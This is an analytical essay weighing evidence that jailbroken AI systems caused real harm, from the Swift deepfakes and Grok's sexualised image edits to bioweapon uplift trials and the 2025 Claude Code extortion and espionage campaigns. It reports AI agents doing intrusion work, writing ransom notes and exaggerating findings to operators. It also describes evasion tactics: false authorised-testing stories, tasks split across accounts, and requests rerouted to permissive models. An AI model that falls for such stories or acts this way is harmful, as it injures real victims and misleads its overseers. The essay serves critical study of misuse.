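The social media analysis company Graphika traced the pictures to 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, users had held daily contests for weeks to find words that would get commercial image generators to make sexual pictures of famous women despite their filters. CBS News listed OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator among the targets. The pictures then spread to Telegram and later to X.

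It isn't certain which tool made the famous pictures of Taylor Swift. OpenAI denied that it was DALL-E, and Microsoft was still investigating, according to a New York Times story relayed by The Western Journal. But 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that members of the 4chan and Telegram groups had been using Microsoft Designer, and that Microsoft strengthened its protections afterwards.

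The Swift images are one of the best candidates for jailbreak-enabled harm in 2024, along with the Storm-2139 network that Microsoft discovered that summer. Swift was a real victim, the image generators had safeguards, and the aim of the game was to get past them. How much the jailbreaks added is as uncertain as it was for Storm-2139, because open image models were available, though some of the contestants might not have bothered without a filter to beat. The pictures would also have hurt Swift much less if X had removed them in the first hour.

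### Grok did it when asked

Two years later, many more people became victims, and it took much less effort. At the end of December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to change their clothes to a bikini or something more revealing. Grok often did so, and some of the pictures were of children. It posted the results publicly, where the people pictured and their followers could see them.

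The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group wasn't a neutral observer, because X had sued it in 2023. Its estimate included pictures of people in swimwear, and one person could appear in many pictures, so it isn't a count of victims. Even if only one image in a hundred was a serious violation, that would still be 30,000 images.

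Very little of this required a jailbreak. xAI, the company behind Grok, had a policy against pornographic depictions of real people, but it was poorly enforced, and a plain request was often enough. In January, after regulators in several countries had started to act, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It announced this block within weeks, which suggests that the earlier lack of one was largely a choice.

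If every company had used a filter from 2023 that no wording could get past to enforce the rules it already enforced, the 4chan contestants would have had to find other tools. The filter would not have helped the women on X, because Grok's users weren't getting past any safeguards. Zou's program provides a lot of evidence about harm from defeated safeguards but almost none about harm from AI content in general, which was far larger in the case of sexual images.

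Grok also removed the need to find an audience, which had held back the propagandists. Apps for "undressing" people in photographs already existed, but their users had to spread the pictures themselves. Grok made the picture and delivered it to the victim's own followers in a single step.

### Two explosions

Zou and colleagues used a request for bomb-making instructions as their running example, and journalists repeated the example. In 2025, investigators in two American cases found that men who caused explosions had consulted a chatbot.

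On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old special forces soldier, had shot himself just before. Seven people had minor injuries. A week later, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game-changer". A computer scientist had used the same phrase when talking to Metz about Zou's paper.

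The details don't support him. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company had an interest in saying so, but anyone can look up the law on fireworks. Livelsberger was a soldier, and with his training he presumably knew more about explosives than most people who ask a chatbot. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, as a search engine would have. The police didn't describe a jailbreak.

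In the second, more serious case, Guy Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. In a criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, federal investigators said that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions. They didn't name the application or say that he had tricked it, so it isn't clear whether it had any safeguards.

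Bartkus also allegedly had a lot of human help. Investigators said Park sent him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives and stayed at his house for around two weeks, during which the two men experimented in the garage. Park died in custody before the allegations could be tested at trial. The chatbot may have filled a gap in what the men knew, but information about this type of bomb has been public for decades and was easier to get than the chemical.

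Both men used AI to prepare real attacks, but there is no public evidence that either needed a jailbreak or would have failed without the chatbot. The full conversations might change that assessment, since a chatbot that answers follow-up questions can be more useful than a web page with the same facts. Biological weapons need a separate assessment because the practical knowledge is much harder to get.

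### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT assisted violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

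Assisting violence and failing to discourage it are different accusations. To show that ChatGPT meaningfully assisted an attack, the states would need evidence of what it supplied and whether the attacker could easily have got it elsewhere, which is missing in the Las Vegas case. They wouldn't need that evidence to show that it failed to discourage someone, because a chatbot could make things worse by agreeing with a violent person night after night, even if it gave him no useful information.

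Neither accusation requires a jailbreak, and evidence of one might help OpenAI. If a user had to work hard to defeat the safeguards, the company could argue that it had taken precautions and that the user was responsible for getting round them. The states' case is stronger if ChatGPT behaved this way in ordinary conversations.

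## Biological weapons in two to three years

Bomb instructions are easy to find, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believed that certain steps in making biological weapons took specialised knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply that knowledge. The models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

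### A capability, a risk and a condition

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026 with no publicly known large-scale biological attack. He was forecasting a capability, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove him wrong.

It is hard to say what would prove the prediction wrong. "A substantial risk" isn't a number, and if he meant 20%, he thought the capability would probably not arrive within two to three years. He also made the prediction conditional on safeguards, so he could credit them if no harm appeared. But researchers can test the claim about capability by switching safeguards off and measuring what people achieve with a model's full help.

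The warning soon appeared without the condition. Amodei left it out of the shorter statement he read to the senators, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), though he mentioned Anthropic's own precautions a moment later. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that some witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared this could happen "in as little as two years".

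The extrapolation was also rough. Amodei measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that trained it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. On his figures, the product grows between about 6-fold and 20-fold a year, so it would be 32 times larger after two years at the slowest rate and 8,000 times larger after three years at the fastest. He didn't estimate how large an increase would be enough for AI to fill in the missing steps.

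Other people were worried too. In 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. A colleague took a box of the unassembled parts to a White House meeting. But Esvelt is an expert who could tell whether the answers were right, which left open the harder question of how much a chatbot could help someone without that expertise.

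### Tests on paper

Early in 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study of whether language models would help people prepare a biological attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of this kind tested written plans and searches for information, not whether people could make anything work in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to the dangerous capability people could already get from the internet. That fits Amodei's own description of the models of 2023, but it is little evidence for or against his forecast, which concerned models that didn't exist yet.

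The models' knowledge had improved greatly by 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. In such tests, the model has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI or their colleagues.

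This is roughly the kind of knowledge Amodei had in mind, but the test supplies a clear description of the problem. Someone working alone would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it correctly to the chatbot, and then carry out the fix by hand.

### Anthropic tightens its safeguards

In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company's trials had shown that the model gave novices notable help with the problem of acquiring a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the decision. They add that earlier trials of this sort had perhaps only eight to ten participants.

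Under its older protections, Anthropic trained a model to refuse harmful requests and gave outsiders a way to report weaknesses, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Level 3 adds separate programs that check conversations as they happen, payments to people who find jailbreaks, vetting for users who need an exemption, and measures against theft of the model. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks that are widely available and work on many different requests. With these measures in place, it rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to get known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

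These protections are only modest evidence that the forecast was right, because the company that made it also decided when to act on it. But OpenAI reached a similar view at about the same time. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Over the following year, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

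A guide can be easy to follow and still fail in the laboratory, so testing whether AI helps novices succeed there requires a different kind of experiment.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such experiment so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

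The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial came close to measuring the capability Amodei had talked about, without the safeguards he wanted.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the AI models.

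So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range for that estimate also included no benefit.

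In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a single project. Participants also did not have to buy anything suspicious, hide from the police, or turn a virus into a weapon.

In other ways the trial was harder, because a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with training and use a newer model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The trial showed no clear sign of this, but all its participants were near beginners.

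### The same models at a desk

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models of the same generation. Their participants worked only on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, some with AI and some without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

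Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Expert scores existed for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the study largely measured how well the models could answer the questions.

Nearly 90% of the study's participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. This was their own impression, and much of that information also has legitimate uses. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model with Anthropic's new protections. Still, their answers don't suggest that safeguards in general were keeping such information from novices in mid-2025.

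The two trials are compatible if knowing how to do the work falls far short of being able to do it. Amodei had described the missing pieces as knowledge, and by the summer of 2025, when the period he predicted began, AI could supply a lot of it. He had also said that filling in those pieces could give many more people the technical ability to carry out an attack. The laboratory trial doesn't show that this had happened, but it was too small to rule it out.

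Tests of newer models haven't settled the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Experimenters scored the plans on 14 points that a working protocol would need, but nobody tried them in a laboratory, and the results weren't statistically significant. Reflection also made a different comparison, testing whether its model, Beam, gave more help than Kimi K3, a model people could already use.

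Comparing a new model with existing ones is a fair way to decide whether releasing it makes things worse, but can hide a trend. If each new model gave novices 10% more help than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the help would more than double after eight releases. Only a comparison with people who have no AI would reveal that increase.

### Scientists behind resellers

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, whereas Amodei had worried about novices.

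| Users | What they wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a covert platform for dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutes | A grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Weeks of help with planning and analysing work on a virus with pandemic potential | Blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
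| One customer of a reseller that served more than a dozen | A complete grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system | Let Claude write it, in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Software for designing molecules based on venoms, mainly as medicines | Mostly let the work through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Help redesigning toxins by computer, and progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

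Anthropic banned the first group's accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described it as a fix for a chatbot that refused too often. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers from it that described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms.

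Anthropic deliberately let the last two projects through. It had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses. It eventually banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported country.

The intentions of all five are uncertain. The same experiment can help design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". Some details look suspicious. For example, one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official reports. But a scientist might do that to protect unpublished work, and people in these countries have to disguise themselves to use Claude for anything. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research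 projects, mostly ordinary civilian science.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because identifying people who may be innocent could put them in danger. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes one X user's fair complaint about "more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to approved customers. But much of the account is embarrassing to Anthropic. If it only wanted to advertise its safeguards, it would hardly have mentioned that its own model helped to build a way round them.

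None of the five cases counts as harm enabled by a jailbreak, since none has a known victim. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that an attack is imminent. But they do show that some people who already have laboratories and training, which the novices lacked, want AI help.

### A doctor accused of making poison

The closest thing to a publicly known biological plot involving a chatbot is a case in the Indian state of Gujarat, where police arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract the poison ricin. An investigator told The New York Times that the physician had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

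The investigator's remark doesn't establish what ChatGPT told the man, whether he had to trick it, or whether he could have found the same information elsewhere. He also had medical training. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would have been unlike the large-scale ones Amodei described. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, places such toxins between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons. Making a virus would be much harder. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared it to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together.

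People planning violence use chatbots. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites interviews in which members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots for purposes that included making their explosives more powerful. This suggests such groups may find AI most useful for weapons they already know how to use.

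### Was Amodei alarmist?

The main evidence that Amodei was wrong is that there has been no known large-scale attack, and the only known plot involved a poison and a trained doctor. Novices with the best models of 2025 were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. Amodei also ran a company that marketed itself as the careful one, and his wording left him room to claim success almost whatever happened.

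His defenders can point out that he never predicted an attack, and that the knowledge he thought was missing became available when he said it would. In 2025, two leading companies found the danger serious enough to act on or flag internally. Anthropic could still rule out that its 2025 models would meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous research. By September 2026 it no longer thought it could rule this out for its newest models, so it gave them stronger safeguards.

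The defence is stronger on knowledge than on practical ability. "Alarmist" fits the headlines better than the testimony, because the headlines dropped the condition and turned a range of two to three years into "as little as two". It is also hard to credit the testimony with the safeguards, since Anthropic had already added some before the hearing. Its research probably led to both.

The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because such attacks would be rare anyway. Suppose AI raised the annual chance of an attack tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. There would still have been a 99% chance of no attack between July 2025 and July 2026, compared with 99.9% if AI had made no difference. These probabilities are so close that a year without an attack barely helps distinguish the two cases.

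A larger laboratory trial would be more informative. Researchers would need well over 500 participants, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubled the novices' 6.6% success rate. They should use current models with the safeguards off, and include people with a year or two of training as well as beginners. If AI still made little difference, Amodei's critics would have a good case about what the models can do. If it doubled or tripled the success rate, the argument would be about how well the safeguards work.

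For that, outsiders would need to see some of what the companies see. A government agency or a few independent scientists could confidentially examine the records behind cases like Anthropic's five and report whether they agreed with the company about the danger and how much Claude had helped. When a plot like the one in Gujarat comes to trial, police could also publish what the chatbot contributed.

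Users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, and Amodei warned in 2023 that bad actors might repurpose these models. If open-weight models come to match the ones that Anthropic now restricts, and investigators still find no increase in serious attempts, it will be harder to argue that safeguards had prevented attacks.

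## Jailbroken agents in the intrusions of 2025

The novices in the laboratory trial could ask a model anything, but they still had to grow the cells themselves. In a network break-in, a model that can run commands can do the work itself. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort its owners. In November it disclosed that spies had used the same product to break into companies and government agencies. In both cases the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards.

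### Seventeen organisations in a month

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the extortionist targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to a network remotely, looking for weak ones. During the break-ins it identified important servers and collected passwords. It also disguised attack tools as Microsoft programs and tried other methods when security software caught the first attempts.

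The stolen files contained social security numbers, bank details, patient records and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' computers as ransomware gangs do. Claude studied each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that appeared when the victim's computer started up. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared extorting an organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in it.

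Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new filter for this kind of activity. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

It is also unclear how much Claude did on its own. Anthropic says the criminal let Claude make strategic decisions, such as which data to steal. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat-intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this operation. The safest reading is that Claude took part in every stage while a person directed it.

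### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the spies gave Claude more independence. The company detected the operation in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

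The group had written software that ran many copies of Claude at once. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords and tried them on other machines, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. It also kept detailed notes so another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, so banning the accounts may not have ended every intrusion.

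People stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work overall. If a person has to do only the remaining 10% to 20% of a job, they can get through five to ten times as much work. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a figure at the top of this range, saying that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

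But Claude also made a lot of mistakes. It often exaggerated its findings, reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check everything. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person ten hours and Claude can do nine hours of the work. The operator can then attack ten times as many targets in the same time, but only five times as many if checking Claude's work takes another hour per target.

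These figures also leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called this the hardest part of the system. The same article opened by saying the group had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but those were the organizations targeted, and most of the attempts failed.

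### A false story about permission

Companies often pay security specialists to try to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Both attackers pretended to be such specialists. The extortionist put the story in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consults as it works, so there was no need to repeat it in every request. The spies claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Anthropic describes what they did as jailbreaking.

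The attacker's story is hard to check because attackers and honest testers make the same requests. An honest tester has the client's permission, but Claude had only the attacker's word for that. At the congressional hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that a request to look for vulnerabilities ought to raise an "instant flag". But security staff routinely make such requests, so a filter that blocked them all would mostly block people trying to protect their own networks.

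The spies also divided the work into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, that each looked harmless on their own. Graham said they spread these tasks over many accounts and routed their traffic through a network that hid its origin. A filter that checked each conversation separately would have had little evidence of the attack.

Anthropic detected the campaign through the group's sustained activity, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. It spent the next ten days banning accounts as it found them, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks.

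The failure in the extortion case is harder to excuse. A story about authorised testing could explain why Claude scanned a network, but no legitimate test includes a threat to publish patients' records. Claude still wrote the ransom notes, and Anthropic doesn't explain why its safeguards didn't stop Claude at that point.

### Labour instead of text

Someone who jailbroke a chatbot in 2023 got text and still had to carry out whatever it described. The text was usually easy to find elsewhere, which is why so many of the earlier cases fail the condition of uplift. Jailbreaking an agent is worth much more because the agent does hours of skilled work. The alternative is to hire people with the right skills, who cost money and may talk to the police.

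Zou and colleagues had expected this in 2023. Anthropic says the espionage campaign relied on features that barely existed a year earlier. Models had become better at writing code, could work for long periods with little supervision, and could operate other software, including network scanners and password crackers.

The August report also describes an attacker who used Claude in the older way, as an assistant. Over nine months, a Chinese hacker or group apparently broke into Vietnamese telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in a standard catalogue of attack methods, but mainly by giving advice, analysing data and writing tools that the attacker still had to use.

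Automating the labour also makes a low success rate easier to accept. Suppose the spies' "handful" was four successes in 30 attempts. An operator with time to attack only three such targets by hand would have a 65% chance of failing at all three. With 30 targets, the same operator could expect four successes, even though each attack is no more likely to work.

Some of this labour requires no jailbreak. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep jobs at US technology companies under false identities, although they seemed unable to write basic code themselves. Much of the help they wanted, with interviews and ordinary programming, was the kind a model would give any employee.

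Attackers who use an agent leave the provider a long record of their activity. Getting lockpicking instructions takes a request or two, but the espionage campaign made thousands at its peak, often several per second, and Anthropic could examine them. A jailbreak is more useful when it controls an agent, but the attacker may not be able to use it for long before the provider notices.

### Ransomware for $400

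In a third case in the August report, AI helped a UK-based seller more by supplying skill than by saving time. The seller had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a full kit for managing victims $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. The seller claimed in the advertisements that the products were only for education and research.

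Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't have written the encryption or the code for avoiding security software without Claude. Even so, the company's analysts considered the ransomware capable, whereas FunkSec's had contained obvious mistakes.

Anthropic banned the seller's account and began looking for malware that people upload to its service or create there. A ban stops an agent running on the account, but here Claude had produced a finished program, and Anthropic couldn't stop the copies already sold from working.

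### How the three cases meet the four conditions

| Condition | Extortion | Espionage | Ransomware seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real victim or loss | Yes, among at least 17 targets | Yes, a handful of about 30 targets | None identified |
| Model had safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker defeated them | Yes, with a false story | Yes, with a false story and divided tasks | Probably, but Anthropic doesn't say how |
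| Model's help made a difference | Very likely | Likely | Very likely |

The ransomware seller's case has perhaps the clearest uplift from AI and the weakest evidence of harm. People who buy ransomware presumably mean to use it, but Anthropic doesn't link any attack to the seller's programs.

Of the three cases, the extortion campaign is the strongest evidence of uplift. One person without Claude might have robbed some of the same organisations, but would have struggled to break into so many networks, read the stolen files and write a tailored threat to each victim within a month. The uplift is less certain for the spies, because a state can assign ten people to a job. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) pointed out that state hackers have long had the advantage even without AI. Claude probably saved this group a lot of labour, though the group might have reached the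 same targets without it.

Both campaigns are still much better evidence for the warnings of 2023 than anything from the two years in between. No jailbreak was reported in the Hangzhou case, and Storm-2139 showed no clear uplift. In the 2025 campaigns, attackers deceived a model into doing work it should have refused, and that work contributed directly to thefts from real organisations.

The 2025 intrusions support the broader warning that jailbreaks would eventually lead to serious harm. They don't fulfill BlackBerry's forecast if it is read strictly, because they came after both deadlines and the model wasn't ChatGPT.

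### Doubts about the espionage campaign

Security researchers were quite suspicious of the November report. The consultant Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

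Anthropic had something to gain. It argued in its report that defenders needed Claude, and Graham called for limits on China's access to advanced chips in his testimony. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models. Anthropic also mistakenly exaggerated the rate of Claude's requests. It first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

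A more practical complaint was that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing security products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack contrasted it with an October report by the security company Volexity, which published indicators for a group believed to be linked to China. Volexity thought the group was using language models.

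Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. That may have protected the most likely targets, but the public still couldn't check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since become more open about indicators, and its September 2026 report includes them for several operations.

Beaumont was right that the techniques were familiar. The spies relied mostly on freely available tools, and Graham told Congress that they had used no fundamentally new methods. But the claim was about who did the work, and familiar attacks can do more damage if one person can carry out ten times as many. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said the use of open-source tools was to be expected.

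Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. Anthropic had said that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, not that it obeyed that share of requests. The attackers didn't need a secret method, since role-play was an old trick.

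Other critics asked why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the spies wanted the US government to notice. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Anthropic's evidence for the attribution included technical traces, the choice of targets, and operators who kept Chinese office hours and took a Chinese holiday off. Anthropic hasn't published all of it. The attackers' nationality hardly matters to the question of jailbreaks, except that a group with fewer resources than a state would have gained more from Claude's help.

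The most serious doubts were about autonomy. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. Anthropic has described its 80% to 90% figure as a share of "tactical operations", of the campaign, and of work that people used to do. These are different measures, and outsiders can't recalculate the figure without the logs.

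People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That was more accurate than the account in Axios, which said that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months and that the timeline "just shrank".

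Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people unimpressed by AI hacking would be foolish to assume it would stay unimpressive. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the spies' methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The later report makes the original account more believable, but both come from Anthropic.

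Better outside evidence comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the messaging app Telegram to control an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent found vulnerable targets, obtained tools for attacking them and launched attacks without human intervention, much as Anthropic had described. But the hacker manually carried out the attacks that Unit 42 confirmed had done damage.

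## The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Most of the evidence about the 2025 intrusions came from Anthropic, and outsiders could check little of it. In the autumn of 2026, Google, the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre all warned of attacks by people using AI agents, and a Japanese regulator published figures showing a steep rise in data breaches.

### 830 breaches in 16 days

Japan has the clearest numbers, because most companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the commission received 303 in September.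 That is a fivefold rise, from about 10 reports a day in September to 52 a day in October.

The duty to report makes these figures more reliable than a database built from news stories, although they leave out financial and telecommunications firms. But they count reports rather than attacks, and a single break-in at a cloud provider can produce a report from each of the many companies that keep data there. At September's pace, the commission would have received about 160 reports in those 16 days, about 670 fewer than it did. The extra reports could have come from 670 separate attacks, or from only seven if each hit a provider with 100 affected customers. The true number is presumably somewhere in between.

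Of the 830 leaks, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four affected more than ten million each.

The figures also don't show how many of the attackers used AI. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but neither it nor Xinhua gives a number. A company that finds its customer records for sale often can't tell what software the thief used.

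### What investigators saw

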